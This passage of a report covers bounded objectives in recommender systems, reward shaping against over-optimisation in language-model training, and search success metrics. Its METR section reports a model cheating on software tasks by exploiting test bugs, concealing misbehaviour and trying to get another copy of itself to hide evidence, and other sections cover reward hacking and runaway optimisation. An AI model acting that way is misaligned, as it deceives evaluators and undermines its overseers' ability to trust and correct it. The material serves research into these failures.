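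In the basic problem, this kind of satiation gives the platform a reason to vary its recommendations but not to stop, because it must show something at every step. Liu and colleagues mention that the platform could also have the option of recommending nothing, with a reward of zero. If b is 2 instead of 3, the third consecutive play is worth −0.25, so a platform with only that song would do better to recommend nothing at that point. An objective that counts plays would still reward the third play.

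A company has its own reason to care about users' satisfaction if dissatisfied users may leave. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models an app in which each item earns some revenue and raises or lowers the user's satisfaction. More satisfied users are more likely to stay. Users who leave may return, but "friction" makes this less likely.

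In one example, moderately satisfied users stay with probability 60% and enthusiasts with probability 99%. Each visit earns 1, and the app values revenue one step later at 90% of revenue now. If people who leave never return, a moderately satisfied user is worth 2.2 and an enthusiast 9.2. If leaving doesn't affect the chance of using the app at the next step, they are worth 6.4 and 9.9. Turning a moderately satisfied user into an enthusiast is worth 7.0 to the app in the first case and 3.5 in the second. This is why making it harder to win users back can lead the app to treat them better, even though it earns less overall.

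### A better policy at almost no cost

A company might accept a more useful policy if it hardly reduced engagement. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) describes such a case. An app shows two items per visit, and the user chooses one or neither. Everyone moderately likes popular items. Most people dislike niche items, but a small minority values them very highly. If the minority is small enough, showing only popular items maximises engagement, so its members never find the items they would love.

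The alternative policy starts by showing one popular and one niche item. It keeps this mix while the user's choices suggest a taste for niche items, and otherwise switches to popular ones. When very few users have that taste, a single visit without choosing the niche item triggers the switch, so almost everyone soon sees only popular items. If each visit counts 99% as much as the previous one in the app's objective, the policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises average utility by 53.4%. If only the current visit counts, it lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises average utility by 29.3%.

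The average is a little misleading, because almost all of the gain goes to very few people. If one user in a hundred values niche items at 99, that adds about 1 to average utility per visit, compared with the 1.9 that users get when both items are popular. The typical user gains nothing and has a slightly worse first visit. Besbes and colleagues leave satiation and inconsistent preferences for later work. Their policy is a way to learn what people like with little loss of utility, but it does not help decide when to stop.

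### When content producers respond

The models described so far take the available content as given. In *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024), producers choose how much quality and how many tricks, such as clickbait headlines, to put into their content. Both raise engagement, but users like quality and dislike tricks.

In a simple version, two producers compete to be shown to a user, and the winner receives 1. Each unit of quality costs the producer 1, while tricks are free. The user's utility is 1 plus quality minus tricks, and the user does not consume content with negative utility. The outcome depends on how the platform chooses between the producers.

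| Platform's choice | Average quality shown | User's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Highest engagement | 0.67 | 0 |
| Random | 0 | 1 |
| Highest quality | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Ranking by engagement produces content as good as ranking by quality does, but producers add tricks until users are barely willing to consume it. Users would be better off with random recommendations, even though producers would then make no effort.

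Capping engagement at 1 unit does not help here, because producers can reach the cap with tricks alone, as the optimiser did with padding. The user's utility remains zero and the quality disappears. Making tricks more expensive can also backfire. Immorlica and colleagues prove that with identical users, average quality under engagement ranking falls as tricks become costlier. Producers still need tricks to compete, so they spend more on them and less on quality.

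If users differ in how many tricks they tolerate, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement, because producers who chase engagement each target a group too small to be worth much investment. But when all users are alike, engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking. For some mixed groups, engagement ranking also serves users better than random recommendations do.

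The model predicts that tricks and quality will tend to appear together. Immorlica and colleagues tested this on a survey of 1,730 people about posts in their Twitter feeds, treating an angry tone as a trick and the number of likes as quality. The correlation was weakly positive (0.13) in the engagement-ranked feed. This is not strong support, because anger may itself attract likes.

### The case for relying on retention

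If poor service drives people away, a company that maximises use over many years has a reason to serve them well, and may not need a bounded objective. Calvano and colleagues prove a version of this. If a user is valuable enough to the app, and their decision to stay depends strongly enough on satisfaction, a policy that often leaves satisfaction below a given level cannot be the most profitable.

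Retention also provides information that session length does not. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that when sessions are long but few people are willing to visit, this suggests the content hooks users without benefiting them. Bing's preference for sessions per user over queries per session rests on similar reasoning.

Retention is enough only if users have real alternatives. In the two-selves model, with q at 0.5 and v at 3, the platform could stretch the session to 6 items before the user quit. If the alternative is worth 1.5 instead of 1, the limit falls to 4. Competition therefore helps, but an engagement-maximising platform still leaves the user no better off than with the alternative. Competition can also put more pressure on the less addictive of two apps. Calvano and colleagues note that this app faces more friction, because users who switch to the other are less likely to come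 back.

The argument also requires that people return because they are satisfied. Both models assume this, and the assumption is the most serious gap in the argument, particularly for products designed to become habits. Calvano and colleagues make the chance of a visit rise with satisfaction, while Kleinberg and colleagues let the reflective self decide whether to open the app. If p rises to 0.9 in the two-selves example, a session lasts 11 items and leaves the user 5 units worse off, so the reflective self would stay away. But if habit or a notification opens the app instead, the user keeps returning, and a year's count of visits looks excellent even though each session leaves the user worse off.

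The company must also be patient. In the example where people who leave never return, turning a moderately satisfied user into an enthusiast was worth 7.0. If the company values revenue one step later at 50% of current revenue instead of 90%, the gain falls to about 0.6. A team with a quarterly target may discount future revenue this heavily even if the company's owners would prefer to wait.

Even a patient company has no reason to keep improving satisfaction once users are almost certain to stay. Calvano and colleagues show that when satisfaction is high enough, showing the content that earns the most is close to optimal for the app. Patience also doesn't help users who don't know what they are missing. In the model of Besbes and colleagues, people who would love niche items keep using an app that never shows them any. If this group is small enough, showing only popular items still maximises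 engagement, however patient the company is. A patient company gives up almost nothing by choosing the better policy, but it still needs some other reason to choose it.

### Estimating the parameters for real users

These models prove that longer use can make people worse off and identify the conditions, but they don't estimate how often this happens to real people. For a given product, that depends on quantities such as p and v, which the platform cannot observe directly. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) asserts that clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. If that is right, p matters a great deal, but its size will still differ between products and people.

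The two-selves model also assumes that the reflective self correctly identifies the user's true interest. Someone may enjoy an evening of videos and regret it the next morning, and the mathematics cannot determine which feeling better reflects their interest.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveys as one way to learn more. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to leave. A platform could also ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare this with how long they stayed. In the first table's row for content that hooks the impulsive self, users wanted 2 items and consumed 4, so the comparison would reveal the overrun. But minimising unwanted time would be a poor objective, since a platform could score perfectly by driving everyone away.

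## Training experiments with bounded rewards for language models

Developers train chat assistants partly by reinforcement learning, using a reward model to score answers. The reward model is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Its score only approximates human judgement, so past some point, further training raises the score but makes the answers worse.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a standard way to measure this over-optimisation, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained a smaller reward model on its choices. When a language model trains on the smaller model's scores, those scores almost always keep rising, while the gold score rises for a time and then often falls. A larger reward model or more data reduces the problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement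 Learning* (2026) still calls such reward hacking a central concern in this kind of training.

If real quality peaks at a moderate reward score, making the reward level off near that point should help. The experiments testing this use rewards that serve as proxies for answer quality. None trains on conversation length, although at least one companion-app developer has done so. The experiments therefore test whether bounding a reward makes it harder to game, and provide only indirect evidence about engagement.

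### Flattening the reward above a reference answer

Many reward models turn scores into predictions with the Bradley–Terry formula. If one answer scores r and another scores r′, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is σ(r − r′), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The scores have no upper limit, but the predicted chance always stays below 100%. A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance, a lead of 3 means 95%, and a lead of 7 means 99.9%.

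Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, used this to flatten the reward. They chose a reference score r_ref for each prompt and trained on log σ(r − r_ref), which can approach zero but never exceed it. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, dropped the logarithm and trained on σ(r − r_ref), which stays between 0 and 1. The difference shows in how much reward a model gains by raising an answer's score by one point:

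| Change in r − r_ref | Raw score | log σ(r − r_ref) | σ(r − r_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From −4 to −3 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| From 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| From 3 to 4 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Both curves give almost no extra reward for improving an answer that is already well above the reference. The logarithmic version still gives full credit for improving a bad answer, while the plain sigmoid gives the most credit for improving answers about as good as the reference. Neither curve is completely flat, but both change how strongly training favours improvement at each score.

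Wang and colleagues tested their version on a small model from Google's PaLM 2 family, using Anthropic's datasets of 44,000 human comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. For harmlessness, the reference was the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was an estimate of the score that only 15% of the original model's answers would beat. As a baseline, they trained the model in the same way on the raw score.

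Reinforcement learning of this kind usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Wang and colleagues varied this penalty to compare models that had drifted equally far. At every distance, the model trained on the flattened reward did better according to two separate AI judges, so the gain did not come merely from training less. Training on the raw reward also led the model to use shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer. The flattened reward substantially reduced both. However, one of the judges was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward model, so it may share some of the reward model's mistakes.

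Flattening also changes the result of adding two rewards together. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has a 45% chance on helpfulness and a 99% chance on harmlessness. Their raw scores add up to the same total, because the second answer's large lead on harmlessness offsets its weaker helpfulness. Adding the flattened rewards favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8. In the experiments, this sum beat the best of nine weightings of the raw scores. It also won when the researchers generated up to 191 answers and kept the highest-scoring one, a method that leaves less room for reward hacking. Wang and colleagues attribute that part of the gain to the better combination of goals.

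### Which bounds worked

Fu and colleagues compared more methods, using the two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and about 33,000 training examples. After one pass through the data, they used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare each trained model's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The win rates below adjust for answer length.

| Training reward | Win rate | Length relative to starting model |
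|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% | 3.4 |
| log σ(r − r_ref) | 47.6% | 1.7 |
| Score rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% | 1.3 |

Training on the raw score ruined the model. In an example from a similar run, a user asked the model to compare prices for trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, and it wrote at length about Caribbean beaches without comparing anything.

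The clipped score did no better, even though it has a ceiling. A likely reason is that the ceiling depends on the average, so it rises as the model's scores rise. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rescaled score also has moving limits and did well at first. But the rescaled score's win rate fell during a second pass through the data, while the sigmoid's stayed high.

Fu and colleagues trained on min(r, 5), the cap defined earlier, and found that lower ceilings reduced the reward-model score but raised the win rate. Making the penalty for drift ten times larger had a similar effect. Capping the reward is therefore one of several ways to stop training from going too far, and developers already use the drift penalty.

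The researchers also tried a reward curve close to a satisficing target. It gave almost no reward until an answer scored about 3 points above the reference, rose steeply there and then levelled off. The model learned slowly at first and later started to game the reward. They also found that the reward model's predictions tracked the judge's verdicts up to a predicted preference of about 80%, a lead of roughly 1.4 points, and became less reliable beyond that, which may explain the gaming. The 3-point threshold was too high because it corresponds to a predicted preference of 95%, so it rewarded the model for reaching scores that mean little.

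The poor result for the logarithmic version conflicts with that of Wang and colleagues, who found clear gains. The two teams used different models and data. Fu and colleagues were also testing a rival to their own method, and used only a weak penalty for drift in the main comparison. The results are therefore weak evidence about which of the two curves is better.

### How much the bound itself explains

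The sigmoid may help partly by stabilising training, apart from any effect on gaming. The training method in the main comparison, PPO, uses a second network called a critic to predict future reward. Very large rewards make this prediction harder, and bad predictions lead to erratic updates. Fu and colleagues prove that bounded rewards limit the variance of what the critic has to predict. With the discount factor they used, 0.999, this limit is a million, which is so loose that the observed training curves are much better evidence than the theorem.

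They then tried four models and several training methods on Anthropic's helpfulness data. With PPO, the win rate of a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model eventually fell to zero under the raw reward, while training stayed stable under the sigmoid reward. Alibaba's four-billion-parameter Qwen3 did not collapse under either reward.

GRPO, a training method without a critic, benefited less from the sigmoid reward. On Meta's Llama 3.1, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw reward. It also fell with the sigmoid, but ended near 62%. On Qwen3, the raw reward finished slightly ahead, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues think this supports the idea that much of the sigmoid's benefit comes from a stable critic.

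The way GRPO normalises rewards offers a further explanation. GRPO generates a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a group contained two answers, 3 and 4 points above the reference, the sigmoid would give them rewards of 0.953 and 0.982. Normalisation would turn these into −1 and +1, the same values the raw scores would produce. Larger groups preserve some of the sigmoid's shape, but the division can still restore much of the incentive that the sigmoid removed. Developers who bound a reward therefore have to check what the training software does to it afterwards.

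In the paper, the sigmoid offers only a limited improvement over the raw reward when each training run is judged at its best point. It mostly keeps performance near that peak for longer, so developers can stop training without perfect timing. DPO, an alternative method that learns directly from pairs of answers without maximising a separate reward score, often did as well or better. On Llama 3.1 it reached about 74%.

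All these win rates also depend on AI judges. For the test-set comparisons, the judge's instructions called for answers that were concise but also engaging, so a high win rate doesn't necessarily mean the answers met users' needs. Two of the researchers checked 200 comparisons by hand and gave the sigmoid-trained models win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the AI judge's 68.5%. They did not check models trained with the rival methods.

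### Stopping at a chosen score

A more direct approach is to find the score at which quality peaks and train the model to stop there. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) did this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, using GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One of the two rewards measured how closely the line matched the wording of the real reply, and the other measured whether it had the same purpose, such as asking a question. The researchers judged quality by averaging other automatic measures of wording and variety, because human ratings would have been expensive.

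Training on either reward alone first raised this quality score and then lowered it. The reward's value at the peak became its threshold θ. The best-performing method then solved this problem:

stay as close as possible to the original model, subject to reward 1 = θ₁ and reward 2 = θ₂

The software learns a weight for each reward during training. If a reward is below its threshold, its weight rises and training pushes the reward up. If the reward exceeds the threshold, the weight can become negative, and training then pushes the reward back down. A cap, min(x, c), is a weaker constraint because it doesn't penalise overshooting.

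Moskovitz and colleagues also tried the method closest to a cap, which maximised both rewards as long as neither exceeded its threshold. It did less well, apparently because training became unstable. Requiring each reward to be at least its threshold worked nearly as well as requiring it to equal the threshold, although the reward for matching the reply's purpose kept climbing past that point. Both of these methods beat ordinary PPO, even though the researchers gave PPO ten runs to find good reward weights, as many as they needed to find the thresholds. The equality method also held up better when they trained it three times as long.

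The results depended heavily on where the thresholds were set. Setting them 10% too low sped up early progress but lowered final quality, while setting them 10% too high let the model over-optimise. The researchers could not find each threshold separately, because the two rewards tend to rise together and so the best pair of values differed from the two individual peaks.

This experiment partly answers the objection that thresholds are arbitrary, since the researchers found theirs by measurement, but they needed a measure of true quality to do so. An automatic search can adjust the thresholds during a single run, which saves computing time but still requires that measure. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a learned reward model and also finds the threshold by comparing scores with a gold model. A developer with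 such a measure could instead stop training when quality starts to fall. But separate thresholds are more useful when several rewards peak at different times, because no single stopping point suits them all.

Thresholds can also act after training, while a model is writing. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces a method called SITAlign that maximises one goal and asks only for enough of the others:

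maximise expected reward 1, subject to expected reward k ≥ β_k for every other goal k

The method includes the usual penalty for departing from the original model. At each step, the software takes the ten most likely next tokens (words or parts of words), estimates how the finished answer would score on each goal, and adjusts their probabilities. A goal that is already comfortably above its threshold gets no weight.

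The paper's argument for thresholds is based on a small test with Zephyr, a model with seven billion parameters. A reward model scored Zephyr's answers for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless, so there seemed to be little need to raise scores beyond that point.

The main experiments compared SITAlign with a method that maximises a weighted sum of goals. They used three models and paired helpfulness with harmlessness, helpfulness with humour, and summary quality with faithfulness to the original. SITAlign improved the GPT-4 rating for helpfulness by 22.3% in the first pair and by about 10% in the second. The weighted-sum method scored higher on the secondary goals, as expected, because it keeps trying to increase them.

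Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the goal. Settling for enough humour is easy to accept, but the harmlessness threshold in the main comparison was a low standard for safety, because it required the answer to match or beat the baseline model in only half of GPT-4's judgements. GPT-4 also both helped set the standard and judged the results. The primary goal remains uncapped, so the method could still over-optimise helpfulness. The paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimisation.

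### When the target is a range

These methods build the bound into the software. A user or developer can instead tell a model how much is enough, but the model may not comply. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested language models on simple control tasks over long runs to see whether they show the runaway behaviour that AI safety researchers had mostly discussed for reinforcement learning agents.

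Several tasks in *BioBlue* concern homeostasis, which means keeping a quantity within a healthy range, as a body does with its temperature. Some of these tasks have one such quantity and others have several. A score for such a quantity could be −(x − 10)², which is highest when x is 10 and falls equally on either side, so a model that keeps increasing x past 10 loses points. In other tasks, the model must balance objectives that have no upper limit.

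In a post about the experiments, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta conclude that runaway optimisation clearly occurs in language models. A model could begin by pursuing a bounded target and later act as if more were always better. The failures began at different points in different runs, but the sequence of actions that followed was usually similar.

The models may have a tendency to maximise that shows once a run gets long. They may instead lose track of the target, or copy the pattern of their own earlier actions. Repeating the target at every step would help distinguish these explanations, because a reminder should fix forgetfulness more easily than a drive to maximise. The tasks are also much simpler than a real conversation. Still, the results suggest that an instruction such as "stop when the question is answered" should be tested in long sessions before it is relied on.

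### Passing the check without doing the task

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* describes unbounded scores as highly susceptible to exploitation. A pass-or-fail score such as task success can also be exploited, because an agent can pass by making failed work look successful.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran into this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, rather than how long the model can run.

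METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. It detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
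| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as failures is METR's usual practice and best matches task success, but it relies on METR detecting the cheating. The rate of cheating may also depend on the prompts and the wording of the tasks.

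METR conducted the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says these conditions did not change its conclusions. It tested a finished model, so it could not show which training reward, if any, had produced the behaviour. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues provide better evidence on that point. They found that reinforcement learning for reasoning made models exploit faulty scores more often.

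Lowering the maximum reward would not have helped METR, because honest and dishonest passes would still have earned the same amount. This is the padding problem again, except that the easiest way to get full marks here is to exploit the check itself. A bound works when answers are actually best at a moderate score, because training can then aim for that score. When fake and genuine successes get the same score, a developer needs a check that can tell them apart.

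Harder tasks require better checks for cheating. Suppose an agent could cheat on any task and pass unless the developer caught it, in which case it would score 0. If honest work succeeds 60% of the time, it scores higher on average than cheating only when the developer catches more than 40% of cheating. If honest work succeeds 10% of the time, the developer has to catch more than 90%. Deducting a point for each detected attempt would lower that 90% threshold to 45%. The incentive to cheat is therefore greatest on the hardest tasks, which may also be the hardest to check.

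If better detection of cheating becomes part of the training reward, a model can raise its score by hiding the cheating instead of stopping it. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and that incidents reported by OpenAI included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer such problems, because they might have learned to evade detection. It therefore welcomed OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, which puts the model under less pressure to disguise its intentions there.

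The same issue arises with reward models trained on human choices. If people choose flattering answers, a sigmoid still rewards flattery until the score levels off. OpenAI withdrew an over-agreeable update to ChatGPT in 2025. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing the finished system with human judgements held back from training and with deliberately difficult prompts. For an assistant meant to meet a need, those judgements would need to cover whether the user got what they came for, which a preference between two answers does not directly measure.

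## Search studies: measuring whether and how fast a need was met

Researchers who study web search have long tried to measure whether people found what they needed. They can ask the searcher, have someone else judge a record of the search, or infer success from what the searcher did. Search companies mostly infer it from behaviour, and user studies help show how well those inferences match people's own reports.

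### Timing 100 difficult searches

*Evaluating Web Search Using Task Completion Time* (2009) tested whether time to success could distinguish two search algorithms. Xu and Mease asked 150 paid participants to describe something they had recently struggled to find online, dropped six unsuitable descriptions and picked 100 of the rest at random. One participant wanted to know which governor of Washington State had served the shortest term in the past hundred years.

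The researchers then split another 200 paid participants between algorithms A and B. Algorithm A was moderately better by a standard measure of result quality. In the end 176 people took part, and about 29 attempted each task on each algorithm. Participants pressed a button to start, searched until they believed they had the answer or thought a typical user would give up, and pressed another button to finish. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

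People were less satisfied with searches that took longer. Across 5,756 user-task pairs, satisfaction had a correlation of −0.42 with the logarithm of time. Taking the logarithm reduces the influence of a few very long searches. When Xu and Mease averaged across users for each task, the correlation strengthened to −0.84 for algorithm A and −0.86 for algorithm B, partly because averaging removes most of the difference between fast and slow people.

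The stronger correlations could come from task difficulty alone, since hard tasks probably take longer and annoy people more on any search engine. A search company needs to know instead whether people become more satisfied when the same task gets faster. Xu and Mease therefore compared the two algorithms task by task and found that a larger difference in time went with a larger difference in satisfaction, with a correlation of −0.44. That supports time to success as an objective for this kind of search, although differences in time account for only about a fifth of the variation in the satisfaction differences. Some of the rest is noise, because different people used each algorithm.

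Participants were faster on average with algorithm A in 75 of the 100 tasks. Typical times were about 183 seconds with A and 215 with B. To allow for differences between people and tasks, the researchers fitted this model:

log(time) = overall average + algorithm + user + task + random error

The estimated difference between the algorithms was 0.16. Since e^0.16 is about 1.17, the same user would take about 17% longer to do the same task with B. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4% to 33%.

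The interval is wide largely because each person used only one algorithm, and people varied in speed slightly more than tasks did. Xu and Mease calculated that if everyone had used both algorithms, on different tasks, the standard error would have fallen from 0.074 to 0.020. To match that precision, the original design would need 1,270 people per algorithm instead of about 90.

The tasks favour speed, because each participant was looking for a particular piece of information that somebody else had wanted and was told to stop on finding it. The result is therefore weak evidence about open-ended browsing, where a longer visit may be better.

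The finish button also recorded when people believed they had the answer. Xu and Mease do not report checking whether those answers were right. A search engine that quickly convinced people of something false would have scored well on speed, and probably on satisfaction too.

### The 30-second rule

In ordinary use, people don't press a button when they finish searching. The usual substitute is to count clicks after which the user stays on the page for more than 30 seconds, because people tend to leave a useless page quickly. *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) traces this threshold to *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (Fox, Karnawat and colleagues), which compared people's own ratings with their recorded behaviour.

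The rule makes mistakes in both directions. In two examples from Kim and colleagues, one person searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm" and spent 55 seconds on a hard-to-read page. Human assessors judged this click unsatisfactory, but the rule counts it as a success. Another person wanted to know what to serve with chicken parmesan and left an easy-to-read page after 19 seconds. The assessors judged that person satisfied, but the rule counts the click as a failure.

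Kim and colleagues had assessors rate the clicks from 7,500 sampled queries. The assessors judged 82.8% of the clicks satisfactory, so labelling every click satisfactory would have been right about 83% of the time. To make the test harder, the researchers used equal numbers of satisfactory and unsatisfactory clicks. They then estimated how long satisfied and dissatisfied people spend on a page, depending on features such as its topic, length and reading difficulty. These estimates predicted the assessors' ratings significantly better than existing methods did.

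A threshold for each kind of page is still the same for every reader. *Personalized Models of Search Satisfaction* found that satisfied people behave differently from one another, and that models fitted to individuals or groups predict satisfaction better than one model for everybody. Jiang, He and Allan (2017), in *Comparing In Situ and Multidimensional Relevance Judgments*, collected judgements of search results on six dimensions of quality and found that time on a page predicted only some of them.

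The exact threshold hardly matters when a company compares two versions of a search engine. Dmitriev and Wu recalculated five of Bing's success measures with thresholds of 15, 30 and 60 seconds, using more than 100 past experiments in which experts had judged whether the change was good for users. The 60-second threshold was never better than the 30-second one. The 15-second threshold was better than the 30-second one for two measures and worse for one, and all the differences were small. This is probably because many errors cancel out. Fast readers whom the rule wrongly counts as dissatisfied appear in both groups of users, so they don't favour either version.

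Errors do not cancel when the change affects reading time. Suppose a search engine starts sending people to pages with the answer at the top, and they leave after 19 seconds instead of 40. The measured success rate falls even though the service has improved. A publisher can exploit the same weakness by putting a long introduction before the answer. The rule is bounded, since ten minutes on a page counts no more than 31 seconds, but it still rewards delay up to the threshold.

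Speed is a much better measure when combined with even this crude test of success. Dmitriev and Wu compared the time until a user's first click with the time until the first click that kept the user away from Bing for at least 30 seconds. The second measure agreed with the experts in three times as many experiments as the first, and disagreed with them in no more experiments than the first did. In the two cases where the measures significantly contradicted each other, the second was right.

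Averaging time over successful searches alone can make a search engine look better when it fails more often. Suppose eight easy searches take 20 seconds each and two hard ones take 120, for an average of 40. If a new version fails on both hard searches, the average for the remaining searches falls to 20, so the new version seems twice as fast. A company can avoid this mistake by also tracking the success rate, or by assigning a long time to each failure.

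### Leaving without a click

Good abandonment is a more serious problem for the 30-second rule, because there is no click to time. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, examined Google searches from autumn 2008 after which the user neither clicked nor searched again for 24 hours. They judged from the query alone whether an ideal results page could have met the need. For the United States, they answered yes or maybe for 54.8% of abandoned searches on mobile phones and 31.8% on computers.

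Those are upper limits, because they concern what a page could do. The researchers next looked at what Google had shown. Across the United States, Japan and China, the page clearly or possibly met the need in an average of 70% of these cases on phones and 56% on computers. *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, by Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, gives the study's American estimates of likely good abandonment as 36% of abandoned searches on phones and 14.3% on computers. If that is right, a measure that treated every abandoned search as a failure would have been wrong about more than a third of those on phones.

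All these estimates depend on guesses about what searchers wanted. Li and colleagues acknowledge this with an example from one of their own searches. One of them was watching a basketball game and searched for "iupui", the name of one of the teams. He only wanted to know which university the letters stood for, saw it on the results page and put his phone away. The researchers would have classified this as a search for the university's website, and therefore as bad abandonment. *Leaving So Soon?* (2012) instead asked searchers for their reasons, partly at the moment they gave up a search. One abandonment in five had nothing to do with satisfaction, so sorting them all into good and bad is a simplification.

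Williams and colleagues tried to identify good abandonment from how people moved around the page. They gave 60 participants five short tasks to do on a phone, such as converting units or checking whether it was a good time to call a friend abroad. Participants attributed 56% of their satisfaction to an answer box, 11% to a snippet (the short extract under a result) and only 25% to visiting a website.

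Satisfaction did not correlate significantly with total time on the results page. It rose slightly with the time an answer was on screen, relative to the answer's size, and fell as people saw more of the ordinary results. Its correlation with the effort people reported was much stronger, at −0.65. For tasks like these, that supports including reduced user effort in the objective.

The best model correctly classified 75% of the abandoned queries, but the researchers had labelled 68% of them unsatisfactory, so a rule that called every query unsatisfactory would have been right 68% of the time. In a larger set of real queries rated by crowd workers, the model reached 68%, compared with 55% for that rule.

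Williams and colleagues gave up some accuracy to make the measure harder to game. Knowing which kinds of answer were on the page, such as a weather forecast, would have helped raise accuracy from 75% to 78%. But if a weather box counts as evidence of success, a ranking program can raise its score by showing weather boxes to people who don't want them. The researchers mostly used signals from the user, such as swipes. The search engine controls these less directly, although a redesign can still change how much people need to swipe.

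Bing faced the same problem in its live experiments. *No Interaction as Indicator of Search Satisfaction* (Machmouchi) describes how Bing first treated the presence of particular page elements as a sign of success, a kind of measure that a ranking program can exploit. Bing later mixed offline and live methods, and then turned to people's behaviour across the whole session. In *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016) added a learned estimate of good abandonment to a success measure, using data on what was visible on the user's screen. They evaluated the new measure on traffic from millions of users and found that counting good abandonment made a significant difference to its performance. Ignoring good abandonment undercounts success, and companies make the opposite mistake when they count everyone who leaves a customer-support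 bot as helped.

### Graded success and return visits

A yes-or-no measure of success gives the same score to a person who finds an answer at once and a person who finds it after several useless pages. *Beyond Success Rate* (Machmouchi, Awadallah and colleagues, 2017) proposed measuring utility instead. It treats a session as a timeline of actions, classifies each action's effect on the user as positive or negative, and combines the effects into one score. Utility matched graded assessments of satisfaction better than success did, and was more sensitive in live experiments. Bing adopted utility measures as its top-level criterion for the thousands of experiments it ran each year.

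Suppose utility is the sum of a search's scores, with 1 for a useful page and −0.5 for each useless page or repeated query. Someone who finds a useful page immediately scores 1. Someone who first visits a useless page and has to rephrase the query scores 0. Both searches count as successes under a yes-or-no rule, but the first has higher utility.

Adding up good actions can remove the upper limit on the score, however. A user who finds the whole answer on one page scores 1, but a user who has to visit three pages for the same information scores 3 if each page counts as useful. The company can prevent this by capping the positive part of the score for each need or by subtracting enough for every extra page. A graded measure can reflect effort better than a success rate, but with the wrong weights it can also become an engagement objective.

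Companies also have a commercial reason to care whether searches succeed. *Effects of Search Success on Search Engine Re-Use* (Hu, Stone and colleagues, 2011) followed a large group of people through search logs and used time-series analysis to separate those whose behaviour was statistically steady from the rest. In the steady group, recent changes in satisfaction correlated moderately with changes in how often people returned. In the other group, satisfaction and return rate moved in the same direction.

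This gives some support to Bing's preference for sessions per user, but it does not prove that success brings people back. Someone with many easy questions one month may both search and succeed more often. Hu and colleagues found that some effects were stronger for a smaller search engine than for the market leader. A dominant company may therefore lose less when it serves people badly, which fits the theoretical point that return visits are a better guide when users have real alternatives.

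### Formulas for a searcher who stops

Search companies can also evaluate a results page before anyone uses it, by having assessors rate the results and using a formula to turn the ratings into a score. Some formulas are based on the assumption that people read from the top and stop once satisfied, so results below a satisfying one add little to the score.

A well-known example is expected reciprocal rank, or ERR. If R₁ is the chance that the first result satisfies the user, R₂ the chance that the second does so for someone who reaches it, and so on, then:

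ERR = R₁ + (1/2)(1 − R₁)R₂ + (1/3)(1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)R₃ + …

Each term is the chance that the user stops at that result, divided by its position. For a page with two results, the formula gives these scores:

| Chance first result satisfies | Chance second result satisfies | ERR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
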